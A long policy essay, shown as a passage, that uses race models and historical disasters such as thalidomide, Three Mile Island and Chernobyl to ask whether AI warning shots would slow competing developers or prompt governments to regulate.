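They prove that the best policy for a regulator who wants to guard against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps the technology at the scale it would choose itself, given what it currently knows. The cap may rise as evidence comes in, and the company can go more slowly if it likes. A company that holds back despite its appetite for risk probably has a good reason, such as keeping its options open in case bad news arrives, and society also gains from that caution. Unlike the other policies that offer the same guarantee, this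 one gives the regulator no reason to abandon it later. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), found that without a hard limit the worst case can be arbitrarily bad.

A speed limit leaves room to respond to bad news, unlike a policy of developing at full speed and waiting to see what happens. But the theorem doesn't determine how high the limit should be, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that to democratic debate. They also think that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. The strength of this argument depends on how well the safety of today's systems predicts the safety of the next ones.

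A planner can also learn from safety research without waiting for anything to go wrong. In a plan Gan calls "learn-then-replay", a laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research for up to a year, then follows the development path it would have taken anyway. Computing power doubles every six months in Gan's scenario, so a laboratory that starts a year late has four times as much. It can match its original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research.

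Gan calculates how productive safety research must be for this plan to keep the monthly danger below a fixed ceiling and delay no milestone by more than a year. At that minimum productivity, the plan cuts the risk of catastrophe during the takeoff from 75 percent to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. If research is less productive, the plan cannot meet both limits. The laboratory also has to do the research early, because a pause after the danger has passed the ceiling cannot undo the months already spent above it.

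## Do competing developers slow down after a disaster?

A single planner who learns from a disaster that AI is more dangerous than expected can slow down at once. A company or country with rivals also has to consider what those rivals will do while it slows down. In a preemption race, each side gains by acting before its rival, even if waiting would be safer, so developers might all continue at the same pace even if a disaster frightened every one of them.

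### Why a shared loss may not deter anyone

Tan models two developers, each of which can deploy an AI system worth V at a cost of I. The system is safe with probability p. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe in which each developer loses D, even if only one of them deployed. If only one deploys and its system is safe, the other gets a share S of the system's value. Tan expects S to be close to zero, because the winner would dominate everything from research to military power.

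The developer that deploys first, the leader, expects a payoff of

L = (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

and the follower expects

F = SpV − (1 − p)D

Going first is better when L is larger than F. Both contain the expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − p)D, so it cancels, and the two payoffs are equal when

V = I / ((1 − 2S)p)

Above this preemption threshold, each developer would rather deploy than let the other do it. The threshold does not depend on D, so it would be the same even if a catastrophe were ten times as harmful.

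D does affect whether deployment is worth the risk in the first place. Compared with a world in which nobody deploys, the leader comes out ahead only if L is above zero, which means that V has to be above the survival threshold:

V = (I + (1 − p)D) / ((1 − S)p)

If I = 10, S = 0, p = 0.8 and D = 50, the preemption threshold is 12.5 and the survival threshold is 25. If the system is worth 20, the leader expects to lose 4 and the follower expects to lose 10. Both would get zero if neither deployed, but a developer that expects its rival to deploy would rather lead and lose 4 than follow and lose 10. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

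In the AI model, holding back protects nobody, because the rival deploys anyway. Under nuclear deterrence, a country that doesn't strike first survives as long as its enemy doesn't either, so D counts only against striking. The threshold for a first strike is therefore the same as the survival threshold, and it rises as war becomes more destructive.

The argument depends mostly on that last assumption. Tan compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy an equally risky system now, and leaves out the possibility that both wait. The defense for leaving it out is that the race has already started, so each developer should expect its opponent to keep accelerating.

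### What the developers learn from the warning

Tan's examples of warning shots include a trading agent that sets off a financial crash, a power-grid system that cuts off hospitals, and criminals who use AI to make a new pathogen. Tan predicts that such events will not slow the race by themselves, because they raise D, which cancels out.

But developers could also learn from a disaster that their systems are less likely to be safe than they thought, and p does not cancel out. In the table, I stays at 10 and S stays at zero.

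| What the developers believe | p | D | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the disaster | 0.8 | 50 | 12.5 | 25 |
| A catastrophe would be worse than they thought | 0.8 | 80 | 12.5 | 32.5 |
| AI is half as likely to be safe | 0.4 | 50 | 25 | 100 |

If the developers learn only that a catastrophe would be worse, the race continues unchanged, as Tan predicts. If they learn that AI is half as likely to be safe, the preemption threshold doubles. If the system's value doubles every year, they would then deploy it a year later, giving safety researchers another year to work.

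The developers wait longer in that case because the prize has become less certain, not because they fear the catastrophe more. The gap between the thresholds also grows from 12.5 to 75, so although they would deploy later, deployment would be an even worse bet than before.

A warning can speed up the race if each developer thinks its own system is the safer one. With S at zero, the preemption threshold becomes

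V = (I − D(p_own − p_rival)) / p_own

If D is 50, a developer that gives its own system a 0.8 chance of being safe and its rival's a 0.7 chance will deploy once V reaches 6.25. If a disaster raises its estimate of D to 80, the threshold falls to 2.5, and at 100 it reaches zero. The more this developer fears a catastrophe, the more it wants to deploy first, because it considers itself the more careful company. Tan finds this reasoning in how Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have justified their companies' speed.

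It may therefore matter whose system caused the disaster. If it was the rival's, and the developer now gives that system only a 0.5 chance of being safe, the threshold falls below zero and the developer should deploy immediately. If it was the developer's own, and its confidence that its system is safe falls to 0.6, its threshold rises to 25. But the rival might draw the opposite conclusion and deploy first, so one developer's loss of confidence would not necessarily slow the race.

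The prediction that warnings fail is right if a warning changes only D, but too pessimistic if the warning makes both developers doubt their own systems.

### When holding back can make a difference

Other models give more hopeful results because, in them, one side's restraint can affect the danger or the other side's behavior. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development. The country that reaches artificial general intelligence first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss of c from catastrophe. A careful country facing an accelerating one has a chance x of coming first, where x is less than half.

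With invented values of 100 for A, 20 for B and 0.2 for x, a country can expect these payoffs:

| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 60 | 36 − c |
| Accelerate | 84 − c | 60 − c |

If the rival accelerates, c cancels out, as Tan found, and accelerating is better by 24. If the rival is careful, accelerating is better only when c is less than 24. The general threshold is (0.5 − x)(A − B). A disaster that raised both countries' estimate of c from 15 to 30 would therefore make mutual care stable, meaning that neither country would gain by accelerating alone.

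However, mutual acceleration would also be stable, so a race already under way could continue after the disaster even though both countries would now prefer to stop together. To stop, they would need a way to agree and to check on each other, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification so strongly.

They also mention that minor accidents might cause a public backlash that shrinks the advantage of being first. In the example, if A fell from 100 to 60, mutual care would be stable with c as low as 12. So a warning could work by reducing this advantage, even if it changed no one's opinion about catastrophe.

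In a version where development takes many rounds, the countries also benefit from gradual progress. Even if c is too small to prevent racing by itself, they may stay careful because careful development brings larger gains in the meantime and the final prize seems far away. A disaster that showed the prize to be close would weaken this restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, also suggests that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

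Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a country might even pause without waiting for its rival. In their model, the winner's superintelligence has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if the winner raced and no chance if it paused. The model expresses the harm from a catastrophe, C, as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

For two equally capable countries in a fairly predictable, winner-takes-all race, the formulas imply that both race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, racing and pausing are both stable. Above 8.9, each country should pause whatever the other does. A sufficiently frightening disaster could therefore end the race without any agreement.

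This result depends on the model's odd assumption that a country that pauses can still win, which makes the "pause" closer to slow and careful development. Against an equally capable rival that keeps racing, the pausing country wins about 18 percent of the time. Its system is then safe, so pausing unilaterally lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 percent. If the country really stopped, it could not win, and no value of C would make a unilateral pause worthwhile.

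Fear may also lead only one country to pause. If the stronger country would win 88 percent of the time when both behave alike, it pauses while the weaker one keeps racing when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The weaker country's chance of winning then rises from 12 to 38 percent. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. That evidence doesn't show how close any government is to these thresholds.

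Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion for companies that care only about their own profits. Their two firms can change speed at any time and see each other's progress. The danger starts to fall as soon as the firm ahead pauses, because safety research begins to catch up. The outcome depends on the hazard the firms face while racing:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), they cannot sustain restraint.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint are both stable.
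- Above (1 − g)α, a policy of always racing is no longer stable.

Here α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 per unit of time. A disaster that raised the firms' estimate of the hazard from 0.3 to 0.8 would make restraint possible, and one that raised it to 1.2 would rule out a policy of always racing. Above the upper cutoff, a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

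Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. With the same numbers and a hazard of 0.8, restraint lasts only if each firm's progress becomes visible within about 0.35 units of time. At a hazard of 0.95, that limit rises to about 0.87. Greater danger therefore makes restraint more robust to secrecy, but with any delay, both firms could still race.

The main disagreement between the models is over what happens when one side holds back.

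| Model | If one side holds back | Effect of greater perceived danger |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | The rival deploys anyway, with the same risk to both | None if only the loss grows; faster racing if each side thinks it is safer |
| Abraham and colleagues | The danger goes away only if the rival holds back too | Makes mutual restraint stable but does not end a race |
| Roussel and colleagues | The danger falls somewhat even if the rival races | Can make pausing the best choice for each side alone |
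| Fudenberg and Koh | The danger falls if the firm ahead holds back | Makes restraint possible, then makes constant racing unstable |

Tan's assumption fits best at the end of a race, when a rival has a finished system and could release it immediately. Fudenberg and Koh's fits better while companies are still releasing one AI system after another and watching each other's releases. A warning would then be most likely to slow competitors well before anyone was close to a decisive system. None of these models includes a disaster that people survive, so using them this way means comparing a world where people think the danger is low with one where they think it is high.

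### Fear can also make people impatient

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, give another reason to doubt that fear leads to caution. According to Tan's summary, people who think extinction is more likely care less about the distant future, because they may not be there to enjoy it, so they invest less in reducing the risk.

The strength of this effect should depend on how long a project takes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a project permanently halves the extinction hazard and that we discount future years of life at 2 percent a year. If the project works immediately, it adds 6.7 discounted years of life when the hazard is 1 percent a year and 7.9 when it is 5 percent. If it takes twenty years, it adds 3.7 at the lower hazard and only 2.0 at the higher one, because humanity has a good chance of dying out before the project is finished.

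A disaster might therefore increase support for quick measures, such as switching off a dangerous model, while reducing support for slow ones, such as basic research on alignment. Impatience could also speed up a race. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain among firms that discount the future more heavily, if the hazard grows as firms move further beyond safety. The cancellation in Tan's model doesn't depend on patience, so the two effects could add up.

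### How much of a warning gets through to three competing laboratories

Gan estimates how strongly competition affects speed in the 18-month takeoff model. Three laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, but each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds. A laboratory that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

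A laboratory will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by enough. Under a common rule chosen to maximize the three laboratories' joint profits, the required reduction is 0.25 percentage points, which makes up for receiving the profits a month later. A racing laboratory requires 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 make up for the later profits, 0.5 are added because the laboratory ignores the danger to its rivals, and 7.5 make up for its lower chance of winning the prize.

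| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same, but arriving early doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan chose the strength of the contest so that laboratories would take the 18 months that the takeoff model assumes. The model therefore doesn't independently predict that they will race this fast. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, and the prize explains less of the difference.

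Gan's formulas can show how a warning might affect the laboratories, although Gan doesn't model one. Suppose a disaster raised the laboratories' estimate of the risk at full speed from 25 to 75 percent. If the contest for the prize were as strong as in the table, they would cut the share of their computing power devoted to capability from 95 percent, the most the model allows, to 50 percent. The takeoff would take 18 months instead of 14.6, and the true chance of catastrophe would fall from 81 to 75 percent.

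If the laboratories followed a common rule, the same change of opinion would lengthen the takeoff from about 48 months to 69. The warning therefore adds about three months when the laboratories compete and about 21 when they act together. Competing developers do slow down in this example, but by far less than their new beliefs would justify if they could coordinate.

One company could also slow down on its own, but this achieves much less than a binding rule. If one company cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the level set by the common rule, the other two slow down only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

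A disaster that drove one of the three laboratories out of business might do slightly more. With only two laboratories from the start, the takeoff lasts about 28 months and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent, because each laboratory has fewer rivals to beat and takes more of the danger into account. This comparison assumes that two laboratories are as dangerous in total as three at the same speed.

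### Responses that change the incentives

Tan thinks a warning can still work if it leads governments to change what developers gain by going first. One way is to impose a liability on the leader alone. If the leader has to pay an extra penalty when its system is unsafe, the expected penalty appears in its payoff but not in the follower's, so it doesn't cancel. With S at zero, the preemption threshold becomes

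V = (I + (1 − p) × penalty) / p

In the original example, a penalty of 100 raises the threshold from 12.5 to 37.5, the value at which the two developers together break even. The penalty has to be twice D because each developer loses 50 in a catastrophe. Even a penalty of 50 would raise the threshold to 25.

Liability would also make developers respond more strongly to later warnings. With the penalty of 100, a disaster that lowered p from 0.8 to 0.4 would raise the threshold from 37.5 to 175. Without the penalty, the same disaster would raise it only from 12.5 to 25.

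Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, and no company could afford twice the cost of a global catastrophe. Tan therefore proposes that developers put up money in advance, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond, and forfeit it if they deploy a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not the system turns out to be dangerous. This penalty is more practical than the one in the formula, but it is different, so the rule of twice D is at most a rough guide. The rule could help regulators set the amount for survivable disasters, where D is finite and easier to estimate.

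Governments could instead reduce how much a developer loses by coming second. Under a windfall clause, developers promise to share any extraordinary profits. Giving the follower a third of the prize would also raise the threshold in the example to 37.5. If the prize were split equally, nobody would gain by going first, since the leader alone pays the cost of deployment.

However, a fixed share would not adjust to new information about D. If a disaster raised D from 50 to 80, the follower's share would have to rise from 33 to 38 percent to keep deployment at the socially best point. Enforcement is also a problem, because a winner powerful enough to dominate its rivals could refuse to pay them.

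In Gan's model, open publication would lead laboratories to choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, each one's research would advance all of them equally, so none could get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research secret, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

The White House accord of September 2026 commits six AI and chip companies to voluntary safety controls and audits. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains just as much from speeding up. The audits could make development safer by increasing safety work. But if every laboratory in the model raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, they would also race harder, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. If they also had a common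 limit on speed, it would fall to 4 percent. The model doesn't measure how well the audits would work.

Developers who agree to a common limit need a way to verify it, and verification gets harder toward the end of a race. Tan expects monitoring to calm competitors early on, when it shows that a rival is years from deployment. Later, it could show that the rival is about to deploy and provoke the other side into releasing an unfinished system first.

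An agreement to pause can also weaken with time. Gan (2026) shows this in *Agreements Have a Clock* with a model of two countries. At the start of the pause, the weaker country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. After two years, it would need less than six, because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause. This leaves less time to detect cheating and respond, so the countries have to pay for more intensive monitoring.

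In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a pause that both respect, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from an open race. A 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to deter cheating. But after 18.9 months, the monitoring this requires costs more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. Here too, an open race remains stable even when a pause is possible.

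A moderate warning would help this agreement last. The example assumes that an open race has a 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If a disaster raised that estimate to 50 percent, the pause would be worth more to both countries, and they could sustain it for more than two years.

A more frightening warning could have the opposite effect. The threat that the other country will start racing again deters cheating. If both countries thought that an open race had more than about a 53 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, a country that caught its rival cheating would do better to stay paused, and the rival would know this. The agreement would then hold only if the disaster had also made cheating look too dangerous. In the example, this happens if the countries come to believe that one country advancing alone has more than a 34 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, up from 20 percent.

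## What did governments do after disasters with other technologies?

In the race models, a disaster mainly changes what developers believe. In practice, much of the response would come from governments, which might pass a good law, a bad one or none at all. They have faced this choice before, after disasters with drugs, reactors, weapons and viruses.

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible, harmful event that draws public and political attention to a problem. In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out why some change policy and others don't.

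One common explanation comes from John Kingdon's 1984 framework, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarizes. Kingdon described three streams in politics that develop fairly independently: problems that people want the government to solve, policies that specialists have worked out, and the political mood. Major change becomes likely when the three meet, which Kingdon called a policy window. A disaster can make a problem urgent overnight, but a workable policy takes much longer to develop, so governments often adopt one that specialists had already prepared. Most windows close before anyone uses them, according to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), and attention may move to a different problem before anyone solves the first.

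A disaster that doesn't lead to reform right away can still help bring it about later. The United States changed its aviation security very quickly after September 11, 2001, but earlier air disasters, such as the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988, had already put all the issues on the agenda.

### Five events and what followed

The table compares four disasters and one near miss.

| Event | Harm | Time to a major response | What changed | Did it last? | Measured effect on safety |
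|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, around 1960 | Deformities in over 10,000 children, 17 of them in the US | Under 3 months from the first big US news reports | US drug companies had to prove that drugs work and wait for approval | Yes | None known |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No detectable effect on health | 7 months to an official report | Operator training, inspections, emergency drills | Largely | The regulator reports lower risk but gives no figure |
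| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 early deaths, and probably thousands from cancer | 5 months | Treaties on warning and helping other countries; safer reactors | Yes | Unclear, as old reactors also stayed open longer |
| Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962 | Very little, but nearly a nuclear war | 8 months | A hotline between leaders; a partial ban on nuclear tests | Yes | None known |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Millions of deaths | Over 5 years to a global agreement | Promises to prepare better and share more | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

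How strongly governments respond to a disaster has little to do with the number of victims. The Three Mile Island accident caused no detectable harm to people, yet it transformed how American reactors were supervised. COVID-19 killed millions and led to a fairly weak agreement after five years.

### A drug law that started out as something else

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in Europe, Canada and elsewhere gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. Thousands of their babies were born with shortened or missing limbs. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to approve the drug because the evidence for its safety was mostly anecdotal. The company seeking approval had nevertheless given it to 1,200 American doctors, according to *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, an official FDA history.

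The thalidomide story became big news in America in July 1962, and Congress unanimously passed a new drug law on October 2. It could move that fast because Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drugs since 1959. Kefauver was mainly worried about high prices and misleading advertisements, and his original bill had too little support in the Senate. The disaster got a version of it through Congress, but according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, that version had lost most of its provisions on price competition and emphasized safety and effectiveness instead.

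Britain, where doctors had prescribed thalidomide, made smaller changes in the 1960s and tightened its drug rules substantially only from 1971. This suggests that having a bill ready mattered more than the number of victims.

It is unclear whether the American law made drugs safer. According to a 2024 article for the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, the FDA had been responsible for drug safety since 1938, and the main changes in 1962 concerned effectiveness. The article adds that its authors know of no published study showing that drugs are safer now than they were then.

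The first point understates the law's relevance to safety. Under the old rules, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days, and it could give experimental drugs freely to qualified doctors as long as it labeled the drugs. The new law ended automatic approval, gave the FDA control over human trials and made companies report serious side effects. The second point is fair, since a law this important has had more than sixty years to produce a measurable benefit.

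Economists have measured a decline in new drugs after the law passed. American companies introduced 233 new chemical drugs in 1957–61 but only 76 in 1967–71. The law was not the only possible reason. Scientists might have used up the easier discoveries, and thalidomide itself might have frightened doctors and companies. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate hearing that the number of adventurous new drugs would have fallen even if the FDA's whole staff had stopped work for a couple of years.

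In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain to separate these explanations. British companies faced similar scientific problems and had the same reasons to fear another thalidomide, but worked under different rules. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell to about a third of its earlier level in Britain and about a sixth in the United States. Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the 1962 law had multiplied the average cost of a new drug by 2.3, or by about 1.9 when they measured the strictness of regulation by how long the FDA took to approve a drug. The missing drugs also seem unlikely to have been mostly useless, because the share of new drugs that were ineffective was below 10 percent both before and after the law.

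A rushed response can therefore last for decades while people understand its drawbacks better than its benefits. If the response is good, its lasting is still a large advantage, as the two-hazard model showed.

### A small accident with a regulator already in place

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The control room's instruments indicated that it was closed, so the operators did not realize that the reactor was losing its cooling water, and the core partly melted. The average radiation dose to the two million people in the area was about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 for a chest X-ray, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. (The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, regulates American reactors.)

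Two weeks after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the president set up an inquiry, the Kemeny Commission, which reported in October. The industry created its own safety body within nine months, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission required better equipment and training, and power companies now practice their emergency plans several times a year. At least two government inspectors work full-time at every plant. Here too, part of the response predated the accident, because the government had first authorized resident inspectors in 1977.

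Birkland thought Three Mile Island changed policy less than the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, which ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law. The effects of Three Mile Island were intangible, unlike oil on a beach, and the politics of nuclear power were already polarized. Yet the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* says the accident affected nuclear regulation more than any other single event in history.

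Both could be right, because the NRC could already change many of its own rules and so could respond to a fairly harmless accident while Congress argued. Its belief that the changes made reactors safer is plausible, but it was judging its own work.

### Safer reactors, fewer reactors and dirtier air

After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986, the Soviet government waited 36 hours before telling local residents. It publicly acknowledged the accident on April 28, after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Five months later, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted two conventions. One commits countries to warn others about accidents that could affect them, and the other to help in an emergency. Engineers also studied and upgraded every reactor of the Chernobyl type. GZERO Media (2026) lists faster shutdown systems among the improvements.

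However, Chernobyl may have done great harm by discouraging countries from building safer reactors. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, studied 34 countries that have had nuclear plants. After the disaster, each country's yearly growth in operating reactors fell by an average of 0.3 to 0.7 reactors, depending on the statistical controls. In the 15 democracies, it fell by 0.7 to 1.2.

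Countries still needed electricity, so they burned more fossil fuel and kept old reactors running past their planned retirement dates. Reactors in democracies became, on average, nearly four years older relative to those elsewhere. Older reactors of early designs have more accidents. Makarin and colleagues' measure of predicted accident risk rose in democracies, relative to other countries, by about a quarter of its overall average. Makarin and colleagues also estimate that the extra air pollution has shortened lives by a total of 318 million years worldwide since 1986.

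That figure is probably too high, and Makarin and colleagues warn against taking it literally. Reactors take many years to approve and build, so most of those that would have opened in 1987 or 1988 depended on decisions from the 1970s. Chernobyl could have led governments to delay or cancel some of them, but it can't explain why nobody had ordered more. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* describes the accident as just one factor in the industry's troubles. The estimate also leaves out any meltdowns that the slowdown prevented, because Makarin and colleagues had no reliable way to count them. There is little other research to check the estimate against; *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) found only a handful of econometric studies on the subject.

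The evidence from Germany is more direct. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany closed half of its nuclear plants and burned more fossil fuel. A study that Makarin and colleagues cite estimates the cost to society at three to eight billion euros a year.

The fossil-fuel industry had opposed nuclear power since the 1950s, and Chernobyl gave it a much better argument. Members of Congress who received more fossil-fuel money were more likely to vote against nuclear power after the accident, but not before it. In Britain, members of Parliament who were openly sponsored by miners' unions each gave about one extra anti-nuclear speech every eight months after Chernobyl, when the average member gave one every four years. Most of the increase came in 1987, around a general election, and the sponsored members did not start talking more about health or clean air.

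A bad response to an AI disaster could follow the same pattern. Suppose an AI system causes a fatal accident, and a government bans new models but lets hospitals and banks keep using their existing ones. If the newer models would have been safer, the ban might raise the chance of another accident for years. It could still reduce the risk of extinction if that risk came mainly from more capable systems.

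### What two nuclear rivals could agree on

In the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Urgent messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed on a direct communications link in June 1963, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Diplomats had also prepared this policy in advance, in test ban talks that began in 1958.

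The arms race continued after the Cuban missile crisis. Both countries kept testing weapons underground, and the Soviet stockpile grew about tenfold over the next 25 years. The hotline made an accidental war less likely without weakening either side's military. The Chernobyl conventions were also easy to accept, since no government had to close a reactor to comply. The race models would predict this pattern, because a frightened country can accept a measure much more easily if it doesn't put the country behind its rival.

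COVID-19 was a harder test because countries disagreed about who should pay for preparation and what each should share. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but postponed the difficult rules on sharing dangerous viruses and the vaccines made from them. The United States had already left the talks. That same month, the American government ordered a halt to its funding of experiments that make viruses more harmful. The order weakens Soares's 2022 argument that governments had failed to act on such experiments even after a pandemic, though a response that takes five years would be of little use in a fast AI takeoff.

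### Why the famous cases mislead

People tend to remember disasters that changed something. In a lecture, Birkland showed a series of earthquakes that had each led to new policy. He explained that he had left out hurricanes because, as far as he could tell, only Andrew in 1992 had influenced state policy as much.

This kind of selection can make reform after disasters look much more common than it is. Suppose 10 out of 100 disasters lead to major reform. If historians write about 8 of those 10 and only 9 of the other 90, then almost half of the disasters they write about lead to reform, compared with 10% of all 100.

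A second selection effect is that people can study only the disasters that someone survived. If the Cuban Missile Crisis had ended in nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study how governments responded. The historical record is therefore evidence of how survivors respond to disasters, but not of how often a new technology will leave survivors.

### Studies that include the forgotten disasters

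One way around the first problem is to choose the countries or cities in advance and include every disaster, whether or not anything changed afterwards. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) did this for floods, storms and other natural disasters in 85 countries. Each country had rated its own progress on 22 safety measures, from 1 (minor) to 5 (comprehensive). Nohrstedt and colleagues compared the change in each country's scores between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with how frequent and severe its disasters had been relative to its own past.

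Most countries improved a little, typically by about 0.2 points, but those with worse disasters did not improve more and, if anything, improved slightly less. The changes varied widely between some countries, though. Chile and Japan are both rich and both had unusually severe disasters in the first period, but Chile's score rose by 0.85 while Japan's barely changed.

Governments give themselves these scores, which is a serious weakness. A disaster can also expose problems that officials hadn't noticed, so an honest government might give itself a lower score while doing more than before. Hong, Ng and Xu avoid this problem by measuring cyclone damage instead of policy, and their results suggest that countries prepare when they expect more storms. But cyclones hit the same places often enough for people to learn from them, and nobody has had that kind of practice with AI disasters.

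A later study, *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022), matched 673 disasters with 3,604 protective measures that the cities reported. Disasters had a limited effect overall, and only recent ones had any. Greater economic losses led to more protective measures in politically stable countries that appoint officials on merit, but more deaths generally did not.

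Cities also tended to prepare for the kind of disaster they had recently had. Almost half of their measures dealt with that kind, and only 17 percent dealt with a different kind. More frequent disasters were associated with fewer measures against other dangers. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, a profile of his research, the American government's focus on terrorism after September 11, 2001 similarly weakened its ability to handle natural disasters, which became obvious when Hurricane Katrina hit in 2005.

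Even when politicians react, they may not move policy in the direction a safety advocate would expect. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) examined 20,409 gun bills in the 50 American states between 1990 and 2014, comparing states that had just had a mass shooting with states that hadn't. One shooting increased the number of gun bills in the following year by about 15 percent, or 2.4 bills in an average state.

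After shootings, the number of laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled where Republicans controlled the legislature. Shootings had no significant effect on the number of laws that tightened restrictions, under either party. The study could have missed a modest effect, because the people who classified the laws disagreed about nearly half of them, and its method can't detect nationwide changes. Still, the shootings most clearly helped legislators who already wanted looser laws. An AI disaster might similarly help whoever is in power do what they already wanted, whether that was restricting AI or building it faster than a foreign rival.

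### Which of these conditions would hold for AI?

Investigators linked thalidomide to a distinctive pattern of birth defects and traced the Three Mile Island accident to a particular valve and the operators' mistakes. Some AI failures would be as easy to trace, such as a trading system crashing a market and leaving a full record of its orders. Others would resemble the engineered pandemic in the eight-condition framework, where nobody may be able to prove that AI played a part.

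Reactors and new drugs also come from a fairly small number of companies, which regulators already oversaw when the disasters happened. Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the American market because companies needed the FDA's permission to sell drugs. The most advanced AI comes from a few companies too, so a government could supervise them in much the same way if it set up a capable regulator in advance. Recalling a dangerous system would be harder, because nobody could collect every copy of a model that people had downloaded, whereas the FDA could run a nationwide campaign to recover the thalidomide that 1,200 doctors had received.

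The biggest difference from AI may be time, because an AI system could become more powerful while a commission investigates it, and a reactor does not. The Kemeny Commission worked quickly but still took until seven months after the Three Mile Island accident to report, which could be too long in a takeoff as fast as Gan's. Congress reacted to thalidomide in less than three months, but it had already spent more than two years holding hearings on a related bill.

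The response would also have to address the right danger. If governments react to AI disasters as cities react to floods, a crash caused by trading software will lead to better rules for trading software. Those rules would be useful, but they would barely change the extinction hazard unless they also covered the companies training the most capable models.

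## When do accidents and near misses make people less careful?

Most failures of a dangerous technology are too small to lead to a new law. The people who run the technology see these failures first and decide whether to stop, fix something or carry on. If nobody gets hurt, they can start to think that carrying on is safe.

The best-known study of how this happens concerns the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how NASA had spent years getting used to the fault that destroyed the shuttle. She called this the "normalization of deviance", a way of normalizing risk in which people notice that something isn't working as it should, decide they can live with it, and then treat it as normal.

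### How NASA got used to damaged seals

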